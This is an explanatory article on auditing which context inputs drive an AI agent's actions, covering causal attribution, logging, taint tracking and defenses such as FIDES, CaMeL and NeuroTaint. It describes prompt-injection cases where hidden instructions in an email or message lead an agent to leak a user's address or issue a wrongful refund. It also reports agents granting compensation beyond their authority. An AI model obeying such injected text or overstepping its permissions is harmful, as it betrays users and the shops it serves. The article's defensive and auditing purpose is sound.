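# How to find out which inputs determine an AI agent's actions

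## What it means for an input to drive an action

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a payment, and reads the result before choosing the next one. It bases each choice on the text in its context, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool outputs, retrieved documents, stored memories and the agent's own earlier reasoning. Any of these can be the reason for the next action. Attribution is the attempt to find out how much each of them contributed to a given action or outcome. The auditor may be the agent's developer, a company's security staff or an outside investigator.

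Older work on explaining AI mostly dealt with the simpler case of a model that maps one input to one output, where the analyst ranks the features of that input. For an agent, *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) frames the question as "why this action now", given the other actions available in its current state. Asking the agent is unreliable because its stated reasoning can differ from the actual causes of its behaviour. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent under an attacker's influence can produce a plausible justification after the fact.

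### The agent loop

Call the context at step $t$ of a run $H_t$. The model turns this context into a probability distribution over possible next actions, $\pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$, and the system draws one action from it:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

If the action is a tool call, the tool runs and returns an observation $o_t$, for example a database record. The action and the observation both join the context, and the next step begins:

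$$H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, o_t)$$

In He and colleagues' version of the loop, the run stops when the model answers without calling a tool. The whole sequence of actions and observations is called the trajectory. Because each action is sampled at random, two runs from the same context can diverge at any step.

A component is one separable part of the context. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts components into five types: user input, the agent's thoughts, its tool calls, observations and memories. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) also counts general instructions, information about the state of the environment, and the list of available tools. The tool list is an input because it limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent with no refund tool on its list cannot issue refunds. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes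 the whole memory store from the records that the system retrieves at step $t$, and only the retrieved records are in the context.

### One refund, four questions

The following example, including its numbers, is invented, but it adapts a case from Qian and colleagues. It is realistic enough, since Amazon Web Services has launched agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

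A customer tells a shop's support agent that order 5512, which cost 84 euros, is six days late, and asks where it is. The agent looks up the order and finds the parcel in transit. It fetches the policy document, which allows refunds once a parcel is ten days late. It also retrieves a memory of customers praising it for earlier refunds. Then it refunds 84 euros on order 5512.

An auditor can ask four questions about each component, which people often confuse. Was it present in the context? Does any of it reappear in the action? Would the action have changed without it? Does it justify the action? All four components were present, but they differ on the other three questions. With all four included, the agent issues a refund in 70 of 100 repeated draws.

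| Component | What reappears in the refund call | Refunds per 100 draws without it | Bearing on whether the refund is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Order number, price | 4 | None: the customer asked where the parcel was |
| Order lookup | Order number, price | 68 | Establishes the delay: six days |
| Policy document | Nothing | 74 | Sets the rule: ten days |
| Memory | Nothing | 20 | None |

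The lookup hardly affects the agent's choice, even though it matches the refund call word for word, because the ticket already contains the same details. The memory strongly affects the choice but shares no text with the call. The policy document, like the lookup, has little effect, yet these two are the only components relevant to whether the agent acted correctly.

Removing the ticket has the largest effect of all because without it the agent has no task. The ticket explains why the agent acted at all, while the memory explains why it chose a refund over a delivery estimate. To study that choice, an auditor should leave the request in place and edit other parts of the ticket, perhaps its tone or the length of the delay.

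A cited document can support a statement without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. They call a citation faithful only if the document was in the retrieved set, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that contains this fact. It may have taken the fact from the page, or it may have already known the answer and attached a page that fits. The output is the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't show which one happened.

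Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can be moved from one passage to another. They had a small open model answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Across three question sets based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the citations they tested moved to the edited passage. The reappearance of the four words in the new answer is weak evidence that the model took them from that passage. They came back in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, because the model tended to repeat its own phrasing.

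An input can also cause a statement without supporting it. *ContextCite* (2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies what supports it. If a model misreads a fact and writes something false, the misread fact caused the statement, but nothing in the context supports it. An agent that misread "ten days" in a document as "two days" would issue the refund because of that document, even though the document forbids it.

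The two kinds of question require different work. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that an output's corroborating sources are the same whichever model produced it. An auditor can therefore use the policy document and the order record alone to judge whether the refund was justified. Whether the memory influenced the refund depends on this particular agent, so finding out usually means running the agent again. Auditors can check presence and reappearance by reading logs and tracing where content came from.

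### Influence as a shift in probability

The simplest measure of influence is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the probability of an action $a$ when one component $c_i$ is removed and the rest are kept.

$$\Delta_i = \pi(a \mid H_t) - \pi(a \mid H_t \setminus c_i)$$

For the memory, this difference is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. For the lookup it is 0.02, and for the policy document it is −0.04, so the document made a refund slightly less likely. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether any refund counts as the same action or only a refund of exactly 84 euros on order 5512.

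A yes-or-no verdict from one rerun would often be wrong. With the memory deleted, the agent still has a one-in-five chance of giving a refund, and a careless auditor who saw that refund would conclude that the memory was irrelevant. With the lookup deleted, 32 reruns in 100 contain no refund, but so do 30 in 100 with the lookup left in. Khan and Bhuyan conclude from their own version of this problem that anyone who edits an input and counts changed outputs should also report the result for the unedited input. Small leave-one-out effects can also mislead when causes act jointly, because if two memories contain the same message, removing either one can have little effect while the other remains.

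### Necessity, sufficiency and the single case

The ticket was close to necessary for the refund, since without it the agent almost never issues one. It was far from sufficient, because with the ticket in place and the memory gone the agent refunds only one time in five. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give both ideas an exact form for single cases. Applied to the memory:

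- The probability of necessity is the chance that the agent would not have issued the refund without the memory, given that the memory was there and the refund happened.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the agent would have issued a refund with the memory, given that the memory was absent and no refund happened.

Qian and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency differently from Tian and Pearl. Their necessity score is the drop in the action's log-probability when a sentence is removed, which is close to the leave-one-out effect. Their sufficiency score compares the full context with the sentence alone. Tian and Pearl's sufficiency concerns adding the memory to a case where the ticket and everything else are already present. A memory about praise could easily be sufficient in that sense and still fail to produce the action on its own, so a claim that an input "was sufficient"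 means little unless the auditor specifies which other inputs were present.

Both of Tian and Pearl's quantities concern one decision, whereas repeated runs give rates. The gap between them is easiest to see by counting. Imagine 100 possible settings of the random numbers behind the agent's draw. With the memory, 70 of them lead to a refund; without it, 20 do. At most 20 of the 70 refunds would have happened anyway, so the memory was necessary in at least 50 of them, or 71%. But perhaps none of the 70 would have happened anyway, if the 20 refunds without the memory all fall on other settings, and then the figure is 100%. The rates alone cannot narrow this down. In general, with $p_1$ the refund rate with the memory and $p_0$ the rate without it,

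$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

where $PN$ is the probability of necessity. The same reasoning puts the probability of sufficiency between 62.5% and 87.5%.

When the memory raises the refund rate, the lower bound equals $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR = p_1/p_0$ is the relative risk, here 3.5. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as enough for legal responsibility, since it puts the probability of necessity above one half. The bound is exact only if the memory never prevents a refund that would have happened without it. That is plausible for a note about praise, but an auditor cannot confirm it from the two rates. The bounds also require that nothing else differs between the two conditions. An auditor can ensure this by deleting the memory and leaving the rest of the context alone. Past runs are a less reliable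 comparison, because those that retrieved the memory may have involved different kinds of ticket from those that did not.

### Total and direct effect

There is usually another step between the memory and the refund. Suppose that after reading the memory, the agent first writes a line of reasoning, "a refund is the best way to close this ticket", and only then calls the refund tool. If we delete the memory but keep that line, the chance of a refund falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. This difference of 0.01 is the memory's direct effect. If the agent instead writes its reasoning afresh, the chance of a refund is 0.70 with the memory and 0.20 without it, so the memory's total effect is 0.50.

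*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with job discrimination. To assess the direct effect of race, a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the applicant had been of another race and everything else, including qualifications, had been the same. In the refund example, a developer deciding whether to delete the memory needs the total effect, because deleting it would also change the reasoning.

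Direct effects depend on what the analyst holds fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. If the analyst holds aspirin at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so its "natural" direct effect is zero. If the patient is given a dose of aspirin with or without the drug, the drug works, so its "controlled" direct effect is positive. Likewise, the memory might still sway the agent if the auditor replaced the agent's line of reasoning with a neutral one.

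This distinction matters more for agents than for a single prediction, because every later step is a new decision. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, purely through what it leads a later step to do. He uses an artificial four-step chain to show how the choice of measure changes the answer. One step retrieves a value, 0 or 1. A later step copies that value nine times in ten and flips it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. The other two steps are not connected to anything.

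Mahale redraws one step at a time and lets the run continue. If the later steps use fresh random numbers, the unconnected first step gets exactly the same total effect as the retrieval, because rerunning from the first step also redraws the retrieval. If the later steps reuse the original run's random numbers, both unconnected steps correctly score zero. But the retrieval also scores exactly zero on about one run in ten, when the copying step flips the value, because its direct influence on the outcome and its influence through the copying step cancel out. Its direct effect on those runs has a magnitude of 0.25. The chain is a constructed worst case, with the two influences weighted equally, but it shows that a score of zero on one run does not prove that a component had no influence.

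### What an auditor wants to know

Suppose the parcel in the example had been eleven days late. The policy would then allow the refund, and the refund would pass any check of the outcome. But if the memory still accounted for most of the probability and the policy document for almost none, the agent would have been right by luck, and it would probably also refund the next customer with a six-day delay.

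Outcome checks miss some real violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it scores as successful even though the agent broke the rules. A review of 32 runs flagged this way, all by OpenAI's GPT-5 on airline customer-service tasks, confirmed 30 of them. Some involved compensation that the agent had no authority to offer. Attribution can also show that a decision was sound. In one of Qian and colleagues' eight test cases, a delivery agent moved a parcel's drop-off point from the front door to the garage after a user reported heavy rain. The memory fields recording the rain and the high risk received the highest attribution scores, as they should have under the agent's instructions.

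Security teams look for untrusted sources that have taken control of an agent's actions. In ordinary work, according to He and colleagues, the user's request is the main cause of an action, while tool outputs mostly supply evidence and details such as names and amounts. An attacker who hides instructions in an email or a web page needs that text to determine the action. In another case from Qian and colleagues, a user asks for the latest email about a project, the email contains hidden instructions, and the agent sends the user's address details to a stranger. Their method gave the email the highest score. But strong influence from outside content is not always a sign of attack. When a user tells an agent to write to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise, the page's language should determine who gets the message.

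Developers can also use attribution to find what to repair. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) discusses a support agent that issues a wrongful refund after reading a message with hidden instructions. The agent decides to issue the refund one step before it calls the refund tool, and the call only carries out that decision. In the invented case, too, the refund tool works as designed, and blocking it would also stop legitimate refunds. The fault is in the memory record or, if the record is accurate, in the retrieval rule that brings it up for a customer who only wanted to know where a parcel was.

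## Tracing where the content of an action came from

Suppose the shop discovers the 84-euro refund a week later. By then the parcel has arrived, the order record has changed, and someone may have edited the policy document. The auditor can no longer inspect the agent's original inputs and has to rely on what the system recorded at the time.

### What the log must contain

Tracing the content of an action first requires the exact context at every step. A saved chat is not enough because it omits much of what the model reads, including instructions, tool descriptions and memories added by the harness, the software that assembles the context and runs the tools. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents an experimental system that saves the complete context before each model call, along with the request that the harness sent to the model's provider. The system also logs tool definitions,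 tool calls, changes to files, and the history of each memory: when the harness selected it, how it turned the memory into text, where it inserted that text, and any later modification.

A record of a tool call is useful to an auditor only if it includes the call's arguments and results. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so the auditor learns little more than that a call happened. Logs also need to include failed attempts. In another of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a human approves the second version. A log with only the final email would make this look like an ordinary run. Even a very large log is not enough if it omits a field that a rule depends on, such as who approved a refund, because nobody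 can then determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule.

The log has to show which model call received each memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) describes a recorder that logs each write, change and search, and links every delivered memory to the model call that included it. Without that link, the auditor of the refund might know that a search returned the note about praise, but not whether the note was in the context when the agent chose the refund.

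The log also needs the model version and settings. An auditor who reruns a step with a different model, or with a setting that makes its sampling more random, is studying a different agent. Providers can change the model behind a name, so Hagar records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) specifies the same two fields for session logs, plus the harness version.

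Someone may also have a reason to alter the log. Nian and colleagues rank the possible protections. The weakest allows additions but no deletions. In a stronger version, a cryptographic hash ties each entry to the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. With digital signatures, an outsider can verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Although this delay was small, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found little reporting of tamper-evident logs.

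Full contexts contain customers' data, so companies will often have to redact them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the log distinguish content withheld under a policy from content the system never captured. An auditor can at least ask for the withheld content.

### From log to graph

A log lists events in order of time. To follow content backwards from an action, the auditor turns the list into a graph. One established model for such a graph is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) takes PROV as a starting point for AI agents. PROV has entities (pieces of data), activities (processes that use and produce data) and "agents", which in PROV means any person or system responsible for an activity. Links connect each activity to the data it used and produced. In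 the refund case, the entities are the ticket, the order record, the policy document, the memory and the refund request. The activities are the lookup, the retrievals, the model calls and the refund itself. The auditor starts at the refund and follows the links backwards to the ticket, the order record, the policy document and the memory.

According to She and colleagues, database researchers ask where a value came from, which records justify it, and how the system constructed it. These questions have exact answers in a database because the query is written down, so anyone can work out which rows it used. A model call has no such query; the model takes in the whole context and outputs an action. Nian and colleagues point out that the log of a run lists the steps, but the auditor has to infer which inputs each step depended on.

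The graph therefore mixes facts with guesses. The log shows that the memory was in the context of a particular model call, but not that the "84" in the refund request came from the order lookup, because the ticket contains the same number. For this reason, Wang and colleagues include the origin of each link in their scheme. They also keep links for influence separate from links for support.

### Taint tracking in ordinary software

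Security engineers have long used taint tracking to follow data through programs. They choose sources, such as text typed into a web form, and sinks, which are sensitive operations such as a database command. The tracker labels data from the sources, copies the label to everything the program computes from that data, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a sink. Information-flow control uses the same kind of label to enforce rules, for instance by blocking a sensitive operation on labelled data.

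The tracker needs a rule for combining labels. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and treat any mixture of the two as untrusted, written $T \sqcup U = U$. The symbol $\sqcup$, called a join, stands for the least restrictive label that still respects the restrictions on both inputs. For confidential data, the label lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that draws on both.

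Data can also affect a result without appearing in it. Imagine a program with the line "if the customer is a VIP, set the discount to 10, otherwise to 0". The discount contains nothing from the customer's record, yet it depends on that record. Engineers call this an implicit flow, and call copying an explicit flow. A tracker can catch the implicit flow because the "if" is in the code. It attaches a label to the branch, known as the program-counter label, and passes it on to everything the program computes inside the branch. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that write out a plan before acting, computes the label of each step $s$ in the plan as

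$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the pieces of data that the step uses, $\lambda(x_j)$ is the label of each, and $pc$ is the label of the branch.

### Why labels strain on a language model

Both parts of this method are hard to apply to a language model. The model may rephrase "dispatch is subject to weather-related disruption" as "your parcel is stuck because of a storm", and a tracker that follows copied characters can't connect the two. The model also chooses between a refund and a delivery estimate through arithmetic rather than a branch in code. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, notes that any piece of the input to this arithmetic can influence any piece of the output.

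The cautious approach is to label the model's output with the join of all the labels in the context. One untrusted email then makes every later action untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, call this label creep. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on a simple agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They blocked tool calls that broke their label rules, such as bank transfers chosen after the agent had read untrusted data. With no attack under way, the share of office tasks the agent completed fell from 75% to 37%, banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%, and tasks in the messaging app Slack from 93.3% to 20%. The share of travel tasks completed did not fall, because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text.

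An auditor who reads the labels only after the agent has acted doesn't block any actions, but learns little. If each label named its source, the refund would be labelled with the ticket, the lookup, the policy document and the memory, which is just everything that was in the context.

The opposite policy is to label only text that the model copied. The refund call would then inherit labels from the ticket and the lookup, which contain the order number and the price. It would inherit no label from the memory, even though the memory strongly affected the choice.

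Several groups have tried a middle way, estimating which inputs mattered. Siddiqui and colleagues pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, this gave a less restrictive label than their baseline, which predicted the label by introspection. *GIF* (2026) slightly perturbs the model's internal representation of a stretch of input and measures how much information about the perturbation appears in the output. *Sightline* (2026) uses attention, the mechanism a model uses to read earlier parts of its input, and removes about half of the labels from inputs that did not flow to the output.

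These methods give an estimate, not a guarantee. *Sightline* proves that, to a first approximation, an input that the model's attention does not read cannot reach the output. It also proves that weak attention to an input does not show that the input had no effect, so an auditor can't set a low threshold and treat every input below it as harmless.

### FIDES and CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the choice

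Two designs avoid much of the problem by changing what the model reads. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that labels each field of a tool result separately. If a field would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can still pass to another tool. For example, if a user asks the model to forward three emails to a colleague, it can request "send the contents of variable 1" without reading the emails, so their text can't affect its decision to send.

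Some tasks depend on what untrusted text says. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. FIDES can pass the emails to a second model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. The main agent sees only this answer. The answer's label records that it is untrusted but contains only one bit of information, and the developer can write a rule that permits actions based on so little.

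On AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent without rules, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules. Under the same rules, FIDES completed 59% of office tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, while the simple agent completed 37% and 20%. FIDES's formal guarantee covers only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues judge that preventing implicit flows too would be too restrictive, because the agent could take essentially no public actions after reading anything secret. In the calendar example, that one bit decides whether the meeting goes into the calendar, which is an implicit flow that FIDES permits by design.

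Google DeepMind's CaMeL makes the agent's branches visible by having it write a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

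One example plan reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm". A malicious message could make the second model return the wrong address, but it could not add another action to the plan, and the address would carry a label showing that it came from the channel. This is much more useful to an auditor than an ordinary log, because the interpreter runs ordinary code and can track exactly how each value moves between model calls. It is still hard to tell which of the second model's inputs determined its output. *SPA*, which divides the work similarly, gives that output the combined labels of all the model's inputs.

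Neither design helps with the log of an agent that its developer built as an ordinary loop, like the one that issued the refund.

### NeuroTaint: reconstructing flows from an ordinary log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool built for that situation. The auditor lists which tools count as sources, such as web search, and which count as sinks, such as sending email. NeuroTaint then looks for three kinds of flow from sources to sinks.

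In an explicit flow, the content of the source reaches the sink, possibly reworded. For example, an agent reads on a museum's website that admission ends at 17:00 and tells a friend to "get there before five". In an implicit flow, the source changes the agent's choice, but its content doesn't appear in the sink. An agent might read a forecast of rain and book a table indoors instead of on the terrace, with a booking that mentions only the time and the number of guests. A delayed flow, which Cai and colleagues call asynchronous, passes through stored memory or another session. An agent might save a note in March that a restaurant closes on Mondays, then use it in June to plan a dinner. A delayed flow can be explicit, if the agent writes "they're closed on Mondays", or implicit, if it just proposes Tuesday.

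NeuroTaint first builds a graph with one node per tool call. Each link carries the source's label, the check that established the link, and a confidence score. When the agent writes something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels as metadata next to the text, and it saves the whole graph when the session ends. A later session that retrieves the text also retrieves its labels. NeuroTaint does not count retrieval alone as a flow, so it checks whether the retrieved content affected the next sink. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents that use a command line, storing labels with files so that they persist into new conversations. Both methods depend on storage that preserves the labels. A memory system that merges ten notes into one summary would also have to merge their labels, which brings back label creep.

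At each sink, NeuroTaint looks for explicit flows with four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. It appends a unique random code to the source's output and searches for the code in the sink's arguments. A match is strong evidence of copying. But NeuroTaint has to insert the code while the agent is running, so this check changes what the agent reads and cannot be applied to an old log.
2. It measures the longest sequence that the source and the argument share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 is enough. If the comparison is word by word, two words in a ten-word argument pass.
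3. It converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the angle between them. The usual threshold is a cosine of 0.60, or 0.85 for text from memory.
4. It splits a long source into pieces and compares each piece with the argument, because one relevant sentence hardly affects the embedding of a whole web page.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that matching by meaning, using embedding similarity, fails on short or restructured outputs. The arguments of a tool call are often as short as "5512, 84". *LMLineage* (2026) compared two matching methods on 71 sentences written by a Chinese-language web agent. Checking every line of every source was slower and less accurate overall than a less exhaustive search, because with enough comparisons some lines match by chance. *LMLineage* also reserves part of each attribution for the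 model's own knowledge. Without this option, a method has to assign every sentence to something in the context, even if the model could have written the sentence unaided.

### A rerun or an opinion?

If none of the four checks finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for an implicit flow. It replaces the suspected source in the run's history with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found." If the agent would no longer make the call, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced it.

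Cai and colleagues describe this step in two ways. In one worked example, they write that NeuroTaint "re-queries the agent" after removing a suspicious email. The method itself shows a judge model the original and edited histories and asks whether the agent would still make the same call, without rerunning the agent. The judge answers true or false and states its own confidence. This takes a single judge query, averaging 457 tokens, whereas a rerun would need many samples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes replay, which reevaluates a decision on the recorded inputs, from asking a model for a rationale afterwards.

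So the result is one model's prediction of another model's behaviour, which may often be right, especially when a web page contains a blatant command. It is least reliable when an input looks innocent, which is when an auditor most needs help. A judge asked about the praise memory could reasonably answer that a customer complaining about a late parcel would get a refund anyway, because it has no information showing that this agent gives the refund only 20% of the time without the memory. A true-or-false answer also can't express a drop from 70% to 20%. The judge's stated confidence can't be used instead, because it is not a calibrated probability, according to Cai and colleagues.

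The order of the checks causes another problem. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the test for implicit influence runs only if the text matching finds nothing. The refund call repeats the order number and price from the lookup. If the auditor had listed the lookup as a source, NeuroTaint would match that text and report an explicit flow from the lookup, which barely affected the choice. It would never test the memory, which drove the choice.

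### How well it did

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, 400 scenarios that they wrote themselves across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and a majority vote over five runs decided each scenario. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flows found, was 0.928. FIDES, which they used as a detector for comparison, scored 0.522.

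| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow within a session | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No flow, though source and sink both occur | 140 | 139 | 46 |
| No flow, clean run | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| No flow, and the model could know the answer | 6 | 5 | 3 |

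NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 scenarios with a shared topic, where the agent's output resembled the source but didn't come from it. These scenarios are the most informative because auditors will often meet the same situation. An agent researching a subject reads many pages that say similar things. The overall score would have been lower if the benchmark had included more scenarios like these.

The detector's settings may also have helped. Cai and colleagues raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, the detector needed a closer match before it would wrongly report a flow in those scenarios.

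The comparison with FIDES is uneven because FIDES is designed to block risky calls, so it treats any path from an untrusted source to a sink as a risk. Most of its 106 false alarms came from runs where such a path existed but, according to the benchmark, no content flowed along it. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because it did not recognise their tools, and this accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The systems scored almost the same on two benchmarks from other groups, with 0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 each on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks measure whether an action was unsafe rather than where its content came from, so they don't test NeuroTaint's main claim.

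TaintBench's labels describe what each scenario was designed to do. Two of the researchers reviewed the templates and some of the resulting runs, but they did not establish the labels by removing the source and rerunning the agent. Finding 37 of 40 implicit flows therefore means that the judge usually agreed with the scenario's design. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that this stronger model blocked some attacks before they reached the sink. If so, those runs had no flow to find, but the benchmark still counted them as misses because its labels follow the scenario's design.

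### What a path leaves open

A provenance record is most conclusive when it rules out an input. If a complete log shows that a document never entered the context, either directly or through a summary, a memory or an earlier step, then the document did not influence the action. This check can rule out most of a company's files in minutes. The record also shows the route that content took and therefore where a developer could have stopped it. For instance, text from a web page read on Monday might have been saved in a note and then used in an email on Thursday.

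The record can't show how much the action depended on each component that reached the agent. For example, the harness retrieved both the praise memory and the policy document, both were in the context when the agent chose the refund, and no text from either appeared in the call. Yet the agent's choice depended heavily on the memory and hardly at all on the policy document. To find this out, the auditor has to change the context and run the agent again.

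## Scoring parts of the context by removing them

The refund rates in the invented example came from repeated draws, which are slow to collect and noisy. An auditor who can run the agent's model directly can measure influence more quickly. The log contains the exact refund call, so the auditor can give the model the saved context followed by that call and read off the probability the model assigns to the call. The auditor then does the same with one component removed from the context.

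### The probability of a fixed action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the call $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, its log-probability is

$$\log \pi(a \mid H_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi(a_j \mid H_t, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

One pass of the model over the text gives every term, because the tokens are already known. Nothing is drawn at random, so there is no sampling error. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the leave-one-out effect on this scale:

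$$s_i = \log \pi(a \mid H_t) - \log \pi(a \mid H_t \setminus c_i)$$

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the component makes the action twice as likely. Suppose the logged refund call has a probability of 0.60 in the full context. (The agent issues a refund in 70 draws out of 100, but in ten of them it writes the call differently.)

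| Component removed | Probability of the logged call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| Ticket | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Order lookup | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Policy document | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Memory | 0.17 | 1.26 |

The memory makes the call about 3.5 times as likely. But scores on this scale can exaggerate a component's effect when the action is rare. A component that raises an action's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 scores 2.30, well above the memory's score, even though the agent would almost never take that action either way. It is safer to report the probabilities next to the scores.

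The auditor also has to decide where the fixed text begins. If the agent's reasoning before the call stays in the context, the score measures only the memory's direct effect, which is close to zero. *ContextCite* gives a similar example: a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The birth year comes from the context, but the age follows from the model's previous sentence, so the source may get no credit for the age. Scoring the reasoning and the call together doesn't give the total effect on refunds either, because it measures how likely the agent was to reason in exactly those words.

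### ContextCite: many removals and one linear fit

Leave-one-out scoring takes one pass for the full context and another for each component, which is expensive for a context of several hundred sentences. ContextCite needs fewer passes because it removes many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into $d$ parts, usually sentences, and flip a coin for each one to decide whether to keep it.
2. Compute the probability of the original response given the sentences that remain.
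3. Convert this probability $p$ to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Repeat with new coin flips, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

The fitted model is

$$\text{logit}\, f(v) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

where $f(v)$ is the probability of the response, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was kept and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

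In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite scored all 98 sentences with 32 removals, and two were mainly responsible for the answer. LASSO, unlike ordinary regression, can determine 98 weights from 32 measurements if most of the true weights are close to zero. In that case, the number of removals needed grows with the number of influential sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

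A weight averages a part's effect over contexts in which other parts may be missing, so it can differ from the part's leave-one-out score. Suppose the context has only the ticket and the memory, and the probability of a refund is 0.70 with both, 0.20 with only the ticket, 0.04 with only the memory and 0.01 with neither. In log-odds, the memory adds 2.23 when the ticket is there and 1.42 when it isn't. A linear model gives the memory a single weight, which without the LASSO penalty is the average, 1.83. Half of that average comes from contexts in which no customer has asked for anything. (On the probability scale, the memory adds 0.50 with the ticket and 0.03 without it, so a single weight would fit much worse, which is a good reason to use log-odds.) ContextCite always keeps the user's question and randomises only the supplied documents. An auditor of the refund could likewise keep the ticket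 and randomise the rest.

*ContextCite* tested the method on summaries and answers from two small open models. With only 32 removals, its scores matched or beat those from leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity at identifying influential sentences and predicting the effect of further removals. In tests with planted instructions, the planted text received the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one exception, a model refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York, and the top score went to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted string. The model also refused when the string was absent, so the score was right that the string had not caused the refusal.

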